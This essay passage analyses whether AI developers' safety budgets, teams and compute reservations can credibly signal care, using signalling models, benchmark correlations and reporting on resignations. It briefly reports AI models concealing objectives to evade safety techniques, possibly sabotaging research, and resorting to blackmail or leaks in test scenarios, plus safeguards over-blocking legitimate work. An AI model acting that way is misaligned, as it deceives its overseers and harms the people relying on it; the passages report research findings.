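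A careless developer might have more to gain from being believed than a careful one. Suppose regulators would otherwise restrict its products, so that a reputation for care is worth $1.2 billion to it and $600 million to a careful rival. At the original costs of $100 million and $60 million a point, the careless developer would be willing to imitate its rival up to 12 points, while the careful one would stop at 10. An outsider who knew what each developer had to gain could allow for this. In practice outsiders are unlikely to know, so they have to interpret a budget that depends on both how careful the developer is and how much it gains from being believed.

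*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem. Each agent has a natural action, which it would take if it had no interest in signalling, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can do more than that. In slides on their later work (2020), Frankel and Kartik use "gaming ability" broadly, to cover skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better assessment, and willingness to cheat. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), the paper that came out of this later work, adds the agent's available resources, so gaming ability can also depend on wealth.

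One version in that paper gives everyone the same cost of exceeding their natural action and lets them differ in how much they want a good assessment. Let *n* be the natural action, *x* the action outsiders see, *y* their assessment, *g* the agent's personal gain from a better assessment and *m* the stakes, which are common to everyone. The agent chooses *x* to maximise

*m* × *g* × *y* − (*x* − *n*)² / 2.

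If outsiders raise their assessment by *b* for each extra unit they see, another unit brings the agent *m* × *g* × *b* and costs it *x* − *n*. It stops where the two are equal:

*x* = *n* + *m* × *b* × *g*.

In a hypothetical example, careful developers would give 8 points of their budget to safety research if nobody were watching, and careless ones would give 2. When stakes are low, developers with little to gain add 1 point for show, and those with much to gain add 7. Doubling the stakes doubles these additions, as long as outsiders respond to spending as strongly as before.

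| Developer | Unobserved | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, much to gain | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Careful, little to gain | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Careless, much to gain | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Careless, little to gain | 2 | 3 | 4 |

At low stakes, a 9-point budget may belong to a careful developer with little to gain from publicity or a careless one with a lot to gain. At high stakes, the two biggest spenders are the developers with the most to gain, and one of them is careless. This illustrates the main result of *Muddled Information*, that as the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. If all four developers had the same amount to gain, outsiders could work out each one's natural action exactly by subtracting the same number of points from every budget.

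Outsiders who understand this will give spending less weight, which reduces the padding but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose natural actions and gains vary equally and independently across developers, each with a variance of 1. The weight that outsiders would find justified by the data then satisfies

*b* = 1 / (1 + *m*² × *b*²).

When *m* is 1, *b* is about 0.68. In this special case, *b* is also the share of the variation in natural actions that outsiders can infer from spending. If the stakes are ten times as high, *b* falls to 0.2, so outsiders lose most of this information even without a cap. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in the reward did no harm until developers reached the cap, because outsiders could respond by asking for ten times as much.

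The loss also depends on which developers have the most to gain. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that online sellers who pay for fake reviews also cut corners on their products, which would be like careless developers having the larger *g*. In that case, if outsiders responded strongly enough to spending, the less careful developers would on average have the bigger budgets. Among AI companies, either careful or careless developers could have the larger *g*, since a careful but unknown newcomer may need outsiders' trust more than a careless incumbent does.

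Showing the same actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. For example, a regulator might learn a fair amount from a safety budget that only it sees, but less once investors and job applicants also see the budget and reward the developer for it.

Frankel and Kartik propose that whoever judges the agents commit in advance to reacting less than the data seem to justify. When *m* is 1, the best weight is about 0.59 instead of 0.68. Agents then do less for show, so their actions become more informative, and the average squared error falls by about 9%. A regulator might be able to keep such a commitment, but competing customers probably couldn't, because each would do better by using the information in full.

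This advice assumes that what agents do for show is useless. If it is productive, Frankel and Kartik's slides recommend a stronger response. Safety research can be useful whatever the motive for it, so a regulator that wants more of it may choose to reward spending on it generously, even though this makes it harder to tell which developers are careful.

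## Safety research that also improves the product

A developer that gets its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. The extra profit lowers the net cost of the research, and a careless developer can earn it as easily as a careful one. The careless developer in the previous section's example ignored its safety researchers' findings, but it has no reason to ignore findings that bring in money.

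In that example, each point of the research budget cost the careful developer a net $60 million and the careless one a net $100 million, and either would gain $600 million from a reputation for care. Suppose each point now also earns both developers extra profit by improving their products, and neither can go above 30 points.

| Extra profit per point | Careful developer's net cost | Careless developer's net cost | Standards that only the careful developer meets |
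|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60m | $100m | 6 to 10 points |
| $30m | $30m | $70m | 8.6 to 20 points |
| $50m | $10m | $50m | 12 to 30 points |
| $90m | Below zero | $10m | None |

Safety research can still work as a signal if it also brings in a modest profit. The extra profit widens the range, because subtracting the same amount from both developers' costs makes the careless developer's cost larger relative to the safer one's. But it also moves the range up, so outsiders who don't know how much profit the research adds will set their standard too low. If the research adds $30 million of profit a point, the careless developer gains $40 million by meeting an 8-point standard, whereas without that profit it would lose $200 million. If the research adds more than $80 million a point, the careless developer will imitate the safer one all the way to the cap.

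The careless developer may also profit more from the same improvement. If it has twice as many customers and earns $60 million per point while the careful developer earns $30 million, the range shrinks from 8.6–20 points to 15–20 points.

In practice, developers probably do the most profitable research first. If the first five points each earn $110 million and later points earn nothing, both developers will do five points even if nobody is watching, so those points show only that a developer can spot a good investment. To win the reward, the careless developer would pay for up to six more points and the careful one for up to ten more, so the standard has to lie between 11 and 15.

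### From backflips to ChatGPT

The best-known research of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI explored the technique as a way to align AI systems with human preferences and used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei then wanted to try it on language models, since people could interact with them and give feedback on the models' output.

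In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. At the end of that year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. A developer with no interest in safety would now want an RLHF team, so having one isn't evidence that a developer cares about safety.

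Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, told Fortune that there were "synergies" between the company's safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because businesses "value trust and reliability".

### The alignment tax

Safety work can also make a product worse or more expensive. The alignment tax is the performance, computing power or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Ouyang and his colleagues found that their training method made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, although mixing in some of its original training text recovered most of the loss. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3's original training had used.

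Recent comparisons between models haven't found that safety greatly reduces usefulness either, though they could easily have missed such an effect. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on several safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and on 40 retail customer-service tasks. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they detected no correlation between any of three safety scores and success at customer service. With about 19 models, however, they could reliably detect only a correlation of roughly 0.62 or more. In an early look at seven models, those that complied less with harmful requests had also seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64), but this pattern disappeared with 18 models.

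Safeguards may make a product worse by interrupting customers' legitimate work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake such work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At about the same time, Anthropic said its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Filters that distinguish legitimate questions from misuse more accurately could achieve that while leaving the model as safe as before, but so could looser filters that simply let more requests through. Customers would get a smoother service either way, and most would struggle to tell which change had been made.

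### Safety spending by companies that care only about profit

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy works out how much companies would invest in safety if they cared only about profit. In the paper's scenario, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These errors cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation. The provider first decides how much safety data to train on, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training before they all compete for customers.

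The provider isn't liable for its model's errors, and the errors don't hurt its reputation. It still pays for safety training because agencies will pay more for a model that makes fewer errors.

Let *N* be the effective amount of safety data behind an agency's chatbot. The agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / *N*^β,

where *a* is the cost that would remain however much data it had, *b* is the cost of errors that more data can reduce, and β determines how quickly data reduces them. If the provider's training leaves room for improvement, each agency adds data until

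*N* = (β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here λ is the price of a unit of data, and *A* is how much an agency's profit falls when its unit cost rises. The formula has no term for concern about harm. But *A* doubles when the market doubles, and if β is 0.5, that raises *N* by 59%. An outsider might well think this growth in safety work meant that the industry had become more careful, even though only the number of customers had changed.

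The provider may invest too little even if the only goal is industry profit, because its training helps every agency but the provider recovers only part of each agency's gain through the fee. Suppose agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, and the provider's data is worth only the square root of its quantity to an agency. The provider then collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies would add some of their own data at either amount. The agencies make up the difference and the chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once.

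But an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits.

So profit is enough to explain a good deal of safety spending. But Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, which become steadily rarer as training data grows. It leaves out catastrophic risks, where profit is likely to be a weaker motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. A company can't lose more than it owns, so any harm beyond that doesn't enter its profit calculation.

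### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer can also appear to have made progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. Researchers call this safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far common safety benchmarks allow it. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score captured about 71% of it. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

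| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
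| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks measure general ability about as well as tests designed to do so. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this group. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, which it was probably going to do anyway. The public still gets a more truthful model, but a careless developer can get the higher score without spending anything extra.

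The models in that study are old, and researchers have since tried to measure good behaviour separately from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), for example, measures whether a model knowingly makes false statements, separately from how much it knows. How closely a safety score tracks ability also depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. On the benchmark's headline metric, a program that always answers "unsafe", which any developer could build, would beat five of the 21 models.

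Tests of models' behavior, rather than their knowledge, have mostly found that safety doesn't automatically improve with ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. Across the eight phone-operating agents in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), general performance correlated at only 0.24 with choosing safely at risky moments. Two of the agents each completed about 53% of ordinary tasks, but when they took a relevant action at a risky moment, one chose safely 88% of the time and the other 31%.

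More capable models can cause more harm. In the coding tasks of *SABER* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to find a workable approach about half as often as the older DeepSeek-V3, but its rate of harmful outcomes was 80%, compared with 72% for the older model. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, though the relationship was weaker in a larger group of models.

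Newer versions are not reliably safer either. Across nine product families in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the newer model behaved better than its predecessor in five and worse in four. As an exception to the general pattern, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-operating agents were generally safer over long tasks, at least in runs that ended with a clear verdict.

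If larger models don't automatically behave more safely, developers have to work to make them safer, so a good score on these newer tests is better evidence of effort than a good TruthfulQA score. It may still be poor evidence that a developer cares about safety, because Ren and colleagues' correlations show whether safety improves with capability, not whether customers will pay for it. For example, resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, but a bank that puts a chatbot on its website would pay well for it.

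### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe its safety work to prospective investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on the cover pages that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets them spend on safety at shareholders' expense, but investors can't tell from it how much they will spend.

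The risk factors Nolan describes give Anthropic a commercial reason to do safety research. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company warned that misaligned models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its systems. A company in that position would want to study misalignment even if its managers did not consider humanity's future.

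Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models, however, have cost it business. The US military wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that other customers might delay or abandon purchases. The profit motive explains this refusal less easily than it explains having a reliability team, although the refusal may have attracted some customers and job applicants.

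The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do. Investors like to hear that safety is good for business, so careful and careless companies would both have reason to play these down in a prospectus. Regulators read the same prospectus, though, and would be more impressed by a company that was ready to lose money over safety.

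### Research that customers won't pay for

If profit explains the research that improves the product, outsiders could try counting only the rest, such as work on risks too distant for any customer to pay to reduce. In the example, suppose this research still saves the careful developer $10 million a point in wages and still prevents harm it values at $20 million a point, but produces no findings its engineers can use. Its net cost is then $70 million a point, against $100 million for the careless developer, so any standard between 6 and about 8.6 points separates them. That range is narrower than the original 6 to 10, but outsiders no longer have to guess how much the research adds to sales.

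This reply is reasonable, and it preserves part of the signal. But it requires outsiders to know which research has no commercial use, and even researchers have been bad at predicting that. In 2017, for example, a simulated figure that could do backflips had no obvious commercial use. Scalable oversight, which is research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, also seems to have little commercial use. Yet Ren and colleagues found that two benchmarks common in that research, GPQA and QuALITY, largely tested general capability, and that people increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for work on making models better at mathematics.

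Models that conceal their objectives were once a purely theoretical worry, but Anthropic now tells investors that its own models have become better at concealing their objectives to get around some safety techniques. As developers hand more of their own work to such models, research on detecting concealment also helps protect their business.

Outsiders can probably learn the most about whether a developer cares about safety from work that reduces its sales. More capable models tend to contain more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, so a developer has to suppress that knowledge or filter the answers, and the filters sometimes block a legitimate biologist. A careless developer would rather keep the biologist as a customer. It might still install the same filters to avoid a lawsuit or a ban, so the best evidence would be a case where the lost sales clearly exceeded anything the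 developer could expect to pay in fines or damages.

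## Safety teams: hiring, pay and departures

In the example of two developers with $10 billion research budgets, the careful one was assumed to save $10 million in wages on every percentage point of its budget that it gave to safety research. If that saving is real, a safety team is better evidence of care than most of what a developer can buy, because a careless developer can use a rival's findings and call its own engineers safety researchers, but it can't easily gain people's trust.

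Many safety researchers entered the field because AI worried them. The argument for the saving is that they therefore care where they work, and will accept less pay from a developer they trust or stay with it longer. Because they attend their employer's meetings and read its internal documents, they find out whether it is careful, whatever it tells the public. So a careless developer has to pay more for the same team for as long as it stays careless. If every step holds, the team meets Spence's condition without help from regulators or customers.

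### What workers give up for a responsible employer

The best evidence on pay comes from outside AI. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as an employer on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very short, low-paid jobs. She asked American workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. A randomly chosen group had first read about the employer's gifts to charity. She then drew the payment at random and gave the job to everyone who had been willing to accept that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum.

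Among 434 workers, those who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The 11% difference was only marginally significant, but it was much larger for workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message removed about 6 of those 7 cents. If AI researchers behave similarly, the best ones would be the most sensitive to an employer's conduct.

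Burbano's second experiment used a real start-up, which advertised data-entry jobs on the freelance site Elance. Some of the 79 bidders read that the company wanted to have a good effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the $130.59 that the rest bid. A few very high bids explain part of the gap, which fell to around $30 when Burbano dropped the extremes and adjusted for the bidders' backgrounds. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, and she could not separate the effect of that phrase from that of the rest.

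People may choose a career differently from a one-minute task, so evidence from ordinary jobs is also useful. *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011) combined about 109,000 Norwegian wage records with surveys in which students and young professionals picked their ideal employers and ticked the qualities they associated with each. An employer's score was the share of respondents who picked it that associated it with social responsibility.

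After adjusting for workers' backgrounds, Nyborg and Zhang found that an employer with a score of 1 would pay about 38% less than one with a score of 0. Adjusting for industry and for the employers' other qualities reduced the gap to 18% for men and about 6% for women. No employer scored above 0.88, so even 18% exaggerates the differences between real firms. If two employers' scores differed by 0.2, their pay for men would differ by less than 4%.

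The journal version, Nyborg and Zhang (2013), also reports a significant link between a responsible reputation and lower wages. But the data covers only employers that somebody had named as ideal, which leaves out those with the worst reputations. A footnote in the working paper mentions a preliminary analysis of earnings reported by roughly 3,000 young professionals a year, which showed no clear relationship between pay and responsibility. They had degrees in fields such as engineering, IT and law, so they are closer to AI researchers than the average Norwegian employee is. However, the main data gives an estimate of 20% for employees with higher education, slightly more than for the whole workforce.

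Nyborg's review *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* describes an earlier American study by Robert Frank that also found a large difference in pay. Frank compared the salaries of recent Cornell graduates with other students' ratings of how responsible the graduates' jobs and employers were, adjusting for sex, courses and grades. Because the students rated types of job as well as employers, some of the gap may reflect other differences between the jobs.

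The table below applies three of these estimates to the running example, where the reward for being believed is $600 million and a point costs the careless developer $100 million. It assumes that half of that cost is pay and half is computing power, and that lower wages are the careful developer's only advantage.

| Source of the estimate | Pay discount | Careful developer's net cost per point | Standards that only the careful developer meets |
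|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian men, employers 0.2 apart | 3.6% | $98.2m | 6 to 6.1 points |
| Mechanical Turk | 11% | $94.5m | 6 to 6.3 points |
| Elance, all bids | 44% | $78m | 6 to 7.7 points |

Only the Elance figure gives outsiders much room for error, and it comes from 79 people's bids for a job filling in a spreadsheet. The $10 million saving in the original example would require a 20% discount.

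### Careful, or only thought to be careful

A more basic problem with using these experiments is that people asked for less pay because of a few sentences that any employer could have written. The company on Mechanical Turk was fictitious, so it had no history of generosity. The start-up on Elance was real, but its message described only what it hoped to do. A careless AI developer could presumably get the same discount by making similar statements.

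If safety researchers accept lower pay from a developer they think is careful, a careless developer has one more reason to imitate a careful one. Careful developers can have a true cost advantage only if researchers know things about a developer that its publicity can't change, and most researchers will learn those things only after they join.

Burbano's follow-up questions suggest why they might then want more money. Workers who took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for 3.9 cents less than workers who did not, though she warns that this is a correlation. A safety researcher could similarly expect a careful developer to provide enough computing power and to act on bad news. Even a researcher with no altruistic motive would value these things and would be annoyed to find them missing.

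How much more a careless developer pays its safety staff depends on how quickly they find out that it is careless. If staff stay for four years, find out after two, and then want 20% more pay, about half the team will know at any time, and the whole team will cost 10% more. If former employees warn applicants, the figure will rise towards 20%, because new recruits will want the higher pay from the start.

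### What staff see and when they leave

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had left by August 2024. He couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such a system and wasn't ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over decisions about what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

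If he is right, staff learned things that no customer could have seen. Some also acted on what they learned by moving to a competitor. Jan Leike went to Anthropic after helping to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had promised computing power. That May, Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of researchers' worries about safety at other developers.

A year later, engineers in general were moving to Anthropic too. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that rivals were responding with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, roughly as a less trusted employer would have to do if the argument is right. But Anthropic was also growing fast, and an engineer could have joined it hoping to get rich. People also moved the other way. OpenAI later hired someone from Anthropic for a safety job advertised at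 $555,000, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026).

OpenAI still had safety staff after the departures of 2024. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, put their number at about 200 during the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He added that other teams had taken over some of the research of the teams OpenAI had dissolved. Losing experienced people may have made OpenAI's safety research worse, but an outsider would not have noticed this from the number of staff alone.

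### Resignations as evidence

A researcher who resigns in protest gives up salary and often shares, which makes the protest more believable than a complaint from someone who risks nothing. A careless developer that hires people who worry about AI therefore takes on a risk in addition to the cost of their salaries, because they may later quit and tell the public exactly what is wrong with the company. A careless developer with no safety team runs less of that risk.

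The resignation that drew the most attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post that had 159 million views within days, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

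Coxon did not work on safety, so his departure is poor evidence about whether Anthropic can keep its safety researchers. He also criticised both companies, so an outsider who believes him should think worse of both but has little new reason to prefer either.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon left, but Hubinger stayed and wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". They may have disagreed about whether working there helps, or one may have had more to lose by leaving. Hubinger's public criticism is probably more informative than his decision to stay, because a company that tolerates such statements from a senior employee shortly before a share sale is at least not hiding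 the problem.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI lost David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports. By early October he had resigned and described the company's culture as "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's complaint is more useful than most because he would have known how the published reports compared with internal practice. It is still one person's judgment, and the company disputes it.

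Counting resignations is a bad way to compare developers, because a large safety team has more people who might leave. For example, if a careful developer had 200 safety staff, each with a 1% chance a year of resigning publicly over safety, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For a careless developer with three safety staff, each with a 20% chance, it would be only 49%. The careful developer would be in the news more often, although each of its safety staff is twenty times less likely to resign in protest. Dividing the number of resignations by the size of the team would give a better comparison, if outsiders knew the size.

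Motives for leaving are also hard to establish. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI who led both research and safety there, left in February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of the founding team had left by then, but Ba thanked Musk in his announcement. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* reported that former employees complained about the lack of safety work and about the company always trying to catch up with OpenAI. Ambitious engineers might leave for the second reason alone.

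Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops former staff from criticising the company. If developers dismiss critics or pay them to stay silent, a lack of protest is weak evidence that staff have no safety concerns.

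In an October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave all the leading developers, going further than any of the people who resigned. If many did so, the pay argument would weaken. It depends on researchers accepting less pay to work for a careful developer, and those most willing to do that would no longer be working for any developer. Those who stayed would tend to care less where they work, so a careless company could hire them for about the same pay as a careful one.

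### The price of a hundred researchers

The $555,000 post gives a rough idea of what a team costs, though it was a single job, probably more senior than most, and the figure excludes shares and the computing power researchers use. At that salary, a team of 100 people would cost $55.5 million a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing. That would pay the team for more than 2,300 years, or more than 1,100 if everyone's salary doubled.

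A team of 100 is also cheap compared with the reward, and that comparison matters more than the one with the developer's cash. With the $600 million reward of the running example, a careless developer would profit from hiring 100 people for show if each cost less than $6 million. Paying 20% or even 100% more than $555,000 would still leave the cost far too low to deter it. The highest pay in the industry might deter it. Fortune mentioned packages of up to $10 million in 2024, and at that price 100 people would cost $1 billion, more than the reputation is worth to either developer.

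A larger team could, in principle, let outsiders tell the two developers apart. If the careful developer pays $555,000 per person and the careless one has to pay 20% more, or $666,000, the careless one stops imitating the careful one at about 900 people, and the careful one stops hiring at about 1,080. Outsiders would have to ask for a team between those sizes, which is at least four and a half times as many people as Kolter counted at OpenAI.

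It is also more people than the whole field had a year earlier. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 full-time technical safety researchers in companies, universities and charities. This suggests a better version of the argument about pay. A careful developer could recruit from nearly all of these researchers, but some would refuse to work for a careless one at almost any salary. A careless developer that wanted 100 experienced safety researchers would need a sixth of the total. It would have to keep raising its offers as it hired the more willing ones, and the last few recruits could be extremely expensive.

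That version works only as long as the supply is fixed and outsiders can recognise an experienced researcher, and neither condition looks secure. The same analysis had projected 484 researchers for 2025 from earlier growth, so people are entering the field faster than projected. A developer can also train or relabel its existing engineers, and few customers would be able to tell them from experienced safety researchers.

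Some researchers might even prefer to work for the careless developer. In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked…*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that a safety job at a big company can be worth taking even if the role is ceremonial. A safety researcher there can keep track of what the company is doing and use the experience later, and engineers may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with a colleague who worries about them. The contributor agrees that a researcher with other good options should usually avoid a ceremonial job, but doubts that most safety jobs at these companies are ceremonial.

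A researcher who wants to reduce harm has reason to work where one more person would make the most difference. That might well be the company with the worst practices, provided its managers listen. The researcher might accept lower pay to work there, which would reduce or even reverse any cost advantage safer developers have. How many researchers think this way is unknown, but Leike's move and Coxon's resignation suggest that at least some prefer to leave a developer they have given up on.

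### Counting safety staff

All these calculations assume that outsiders can see how large a safety team is. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). She called her result a rough estimate and thought the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, puts the figure at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. That number is second-hand, and the summary notes that nobody has defined which jobs count as safety jobs.

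The size of a safety team depends heavily on who is counted. The 2025 field analysis counted 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Kolter's figure of about 200 for OpenAI came a year later, but growth is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap. He included people who build guardrails, write the specification for how the models should behave, and carry out investigations. This is all safety work in some sense, but much of it also improves the product, so a careless developer could report a team of the same size without hiring anyone.

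xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams, according to two people who spoke to The Washington Post for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in 2026. Since a team of 100 would have been cheap, xAI's choice suggests that it saw little reward in looking careful or didn't want the staff. Outsiders can reasonably count the lack of a meaningful safety team against xAI without giving its competitors much credit for having one.

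Job advertisements are public, but they reveal little about safety hiring. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research of all kinds made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%. They did not count safety research separately, and they caution that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

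The Future of Life Institute asked all nine companies about their safety teams in a survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it. Among the companies that answered the question about teams, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number of staff. A hospital or regulator that wanted to judge developers by team size would therefore have an official figure for only one of the nine, and nothing to compare it with.

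Turnover would be a more useful measure than team size. If staff really do learn whether their employer is careful, a careless developer should lose more of its safety researchers within a few years, and relabeling engineers as safety researchers would not bring back those who left. A developer could publish the percentage of safety researchers hired two years ago who still work there on safety. But it could raise that percentage by paying them in stock that they forfeit if they leave early, so outsiders would also need to see the terms of their contracts.

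## Compute reserved for safety

Hiring a safety team costs a large AI developer little compared with what it could gain from a reputation for care. Giving that team a large share of the company's compute, the processing power of its chips, could cost much more. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't train the next model or answer customers' questions. This opportunity cost is highest for the developer in the greatest hurry. If careless developers are in more of a hurry than careful ones, reserving compute costs careful developers less, as Spence's condition requires, even if both pay the same for chips and staff. Reserved compute is therefore a more promising signal than the other two that developers point to, safety teams and published papers.

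The size of the cost depends on how much a lack of chips slows research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour includes work that AI does. If a developer moves 6% of its research chips to safety, progress slows by about 2.7%, since compute has an exponent of 0.45 and 0.94^0.45 is 0.973. Moving 20% slows it by just under 10%. The exponents are rough, but it is plausible that having less compute slows progress, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work.

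Now take two developers with the same number of research chips, all of them in use, and each a year away from its next model. By the formula, a developer that gives a share *s* of its chips to safety finishes late by

365 × ((1 − *s*)^(−0.45) − 1) days.

Each day of delay costs the careless developer $60 million but the careful one only $30 million, because the careful one weighs the harm a rushed release might do against the profit from being early. As before, either would gain $600 million from being thought careful. The careless developer will therefore accept a delay of up to 10 days and the careful one up to 20, which correspond to reserving 5.8% and 11.2% of their chips for safety. Only the careful developer would meet a standard set between those two shares.

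This range exists only if the careful developer loses less by waiting, which may not be true. A careful developer may be desperate to be first because it fears what a careless rival would do with the lead. If a day's delay also costs the careful developer $60 million, the range disappears.

### Spare chips and short supply

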